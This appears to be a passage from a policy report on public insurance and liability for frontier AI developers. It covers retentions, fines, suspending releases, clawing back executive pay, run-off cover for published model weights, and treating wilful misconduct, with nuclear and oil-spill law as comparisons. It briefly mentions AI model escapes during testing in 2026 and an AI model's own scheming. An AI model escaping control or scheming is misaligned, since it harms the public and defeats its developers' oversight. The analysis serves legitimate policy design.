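A larger retention adds less than it seems to, because full recourse after a breach already puts all $12 billion of the developer's assets at risk. It becomes a real penalty only if the developer must set cash aside, but locking up more than half of its assets might bankrupt it. Whatever the size of the retention, the state should pay victims from the first dollar and then collect the retention from the developer. Otherwise victims would bear the risk that the developer could not pay its share.

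A surcharge is easier to adjust, and the state can remove it as soon as the developer fixes the problem. If the money goes into the fund that pays claims, the surcharge also helps pay future victims. In a voluntary scheme, though, the developer might leave.

Fines on AI developers would have to be much larger than nuclear fines. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists 73 serious enforcement actions, of which 14 carried proposed fines totalling $188,000, or about $13,400 each. There were 71 serious actions in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Nuclear operators presumably obey the NRC because it can close a plant, and the fines mainly put the violation on record. Large fines on AI developers would be most useful for deterring concealment.

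Suspending new releases is probably the strongest of the five, because it delays the developer and reduces the danger while it lasts. The suspension would also have to apply to use inside the company, because the escapes of 2026 happened during testing. If the state can only withhold cover and the developer releases the model anyway, the state should still pay the people the model harms and recover the money from the developer, as it would for any other breach.

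Claims on executives' pay would raise little money. Even $100 million from each of five executives would cover less than 3 percent of the $18 billion shortfall. The claims are meant to influence the people who make the decisions. If an executive would lose $100 million only after a disaster, raising its annual probability by 2 percentage points would cost her an expected $2 million a year, and a bonus for an early release could easily exceed that. So she should forfeit the pay when the state proves a serious breach, whether or not a disaster follows, and she should not be able to insure against the loss. Executives might avoid learning about problems, so the penalty should also apply to those who failed to set up proper reporting.

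### When cover ends but the model remains

Cover can end because the state cancels it, the developer leaves, or the law behind it expires, but the models stay in use. If cover depends on the date of the harm, someone injured by an old model the day after cancellation gets nothing. It would be better to tie cover to the model, so that any model released while the developer was covered stays covered for as long as people use it. Insurers call this run-off cover.

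The cost of run-off cover depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model. Suppose a model has an expected loss of $20 million a year. If it runs only on the developer's own servers and the developer can switch it off within a month, the run-off costs about $1.7 million. If the developer published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone may have a copy and nobody can recall it. Suppose its expected loss then falls by a fifth each year as newer models replace it and defenders adapt. The total is

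$20 million + $16 million + $12.8 million + … = $20 million ÷ 0.2 = $100 million,

or 60 times as much. The decline is an assumption, and the danger might rise at first if attackers found new uses for the model.

The state should collect that $100 million before the developer publishes the weights, since the developer may no longer exist when the claims arrive. Supporters of open models could fairly object that making publication so expensive would burden the researchers and small companies that benefit from them. Charging only for frontier models would largely meet that objection. The state should also be able to recover compensation from anyone who removes a published model's safeguards and then causes harm, as happens with uninsured drivers in Britain.

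A notice period protects people while the parties make other arrangements. Under the oil treaties, insurance does not count if it can end before its stated expiry date with less than three months' notice to the authorities, unless a new certificate replaces the old one. For AI, the state could cover existing models for three months after it decides to cancel, but exclude new ones immediately. By the end of that period, the developer would have to fix the breach, find other cover or switch off the models it still controls. The run-off charge would pay for any remaining claims.

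Nuclear law also extends some coverage past its own expiry date. The indemnity for small reactors applies to any plant whose construction permit was issued before the end of 2065, even if the plant gets its operating licence later. Congress gave the Energy Department's contractors less protection against expiry. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown 2021), written for a contractors' group, lists lapses in 1987–88 and 2002–06. The 1988 law had to replace substitute indemnities that some contracts had carried during the first gap. An AI backstop that Congress renewed every few years could also lapse, so the original law should promise that models released under it will stay covered.

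The oil treaties bar any lawsuit more than six years after the incident. If an AI agent wrote faulty software in 2027 and attackers first exploited it in 2034, the victims would get nothing under that rule. Under the nuclear rule, the time limit runs from the day the victim learns of the injury and its cause, which suits AI better.

### Deliberate wrongdoing

Insurers normally refuse to pay for harm that the insured caused on purpose, and even the oil spill treaties let them refuse if the shipowner's own wilful misconduct caused the spill. The international fund has no such exception, so victims can turn to it. The owner loses the cap on its liability if it intended the damage, or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that such damage would probably result".

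That wording would be too lenient for AI. A chief executive who knowingly accepted a 5 percent chance of catastrophe would not have known that damage would *probably* result, so the cap would still protect the company. If the state pays the victims in any case, it can apply a stricter test for recourse against the developer, such as whether senior managers knew they were breaking a condition. An AI model's own scheming should not count as the developer's wilful misconduct, but ignoring evidence of it should.

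The state should therefore pay victims after deliberate wrongdoing, and exclude only people who took part in it. Private insurers will probably insist on keeping their exclusion, which leaves a gap in the lower layers. Suppose that an industry pool fills it, so the pool pays the first $20 billion of the $30 billion loss and the state pays the other $10 billion. The developer's $12 billion then goes to whoever has first claim:

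| Who recovers first | Pool bears | State bears |
|---|---|---|
| State | $18 billion | $0 |
| Pool | $8 billion | $10 billion |

If four other developers shared the pool's loss equally, each would pay $4.5 billion under the first rule and $2 billion under the second. Repaying the state first gives rivals a stronger reason to report a developer that is breaking the rules. But it also makes careful companies pay for a violation they may have had no way to detect. A bill that size, on top of the damage a disaster would do to the whole industry, could bankrupt some of them.
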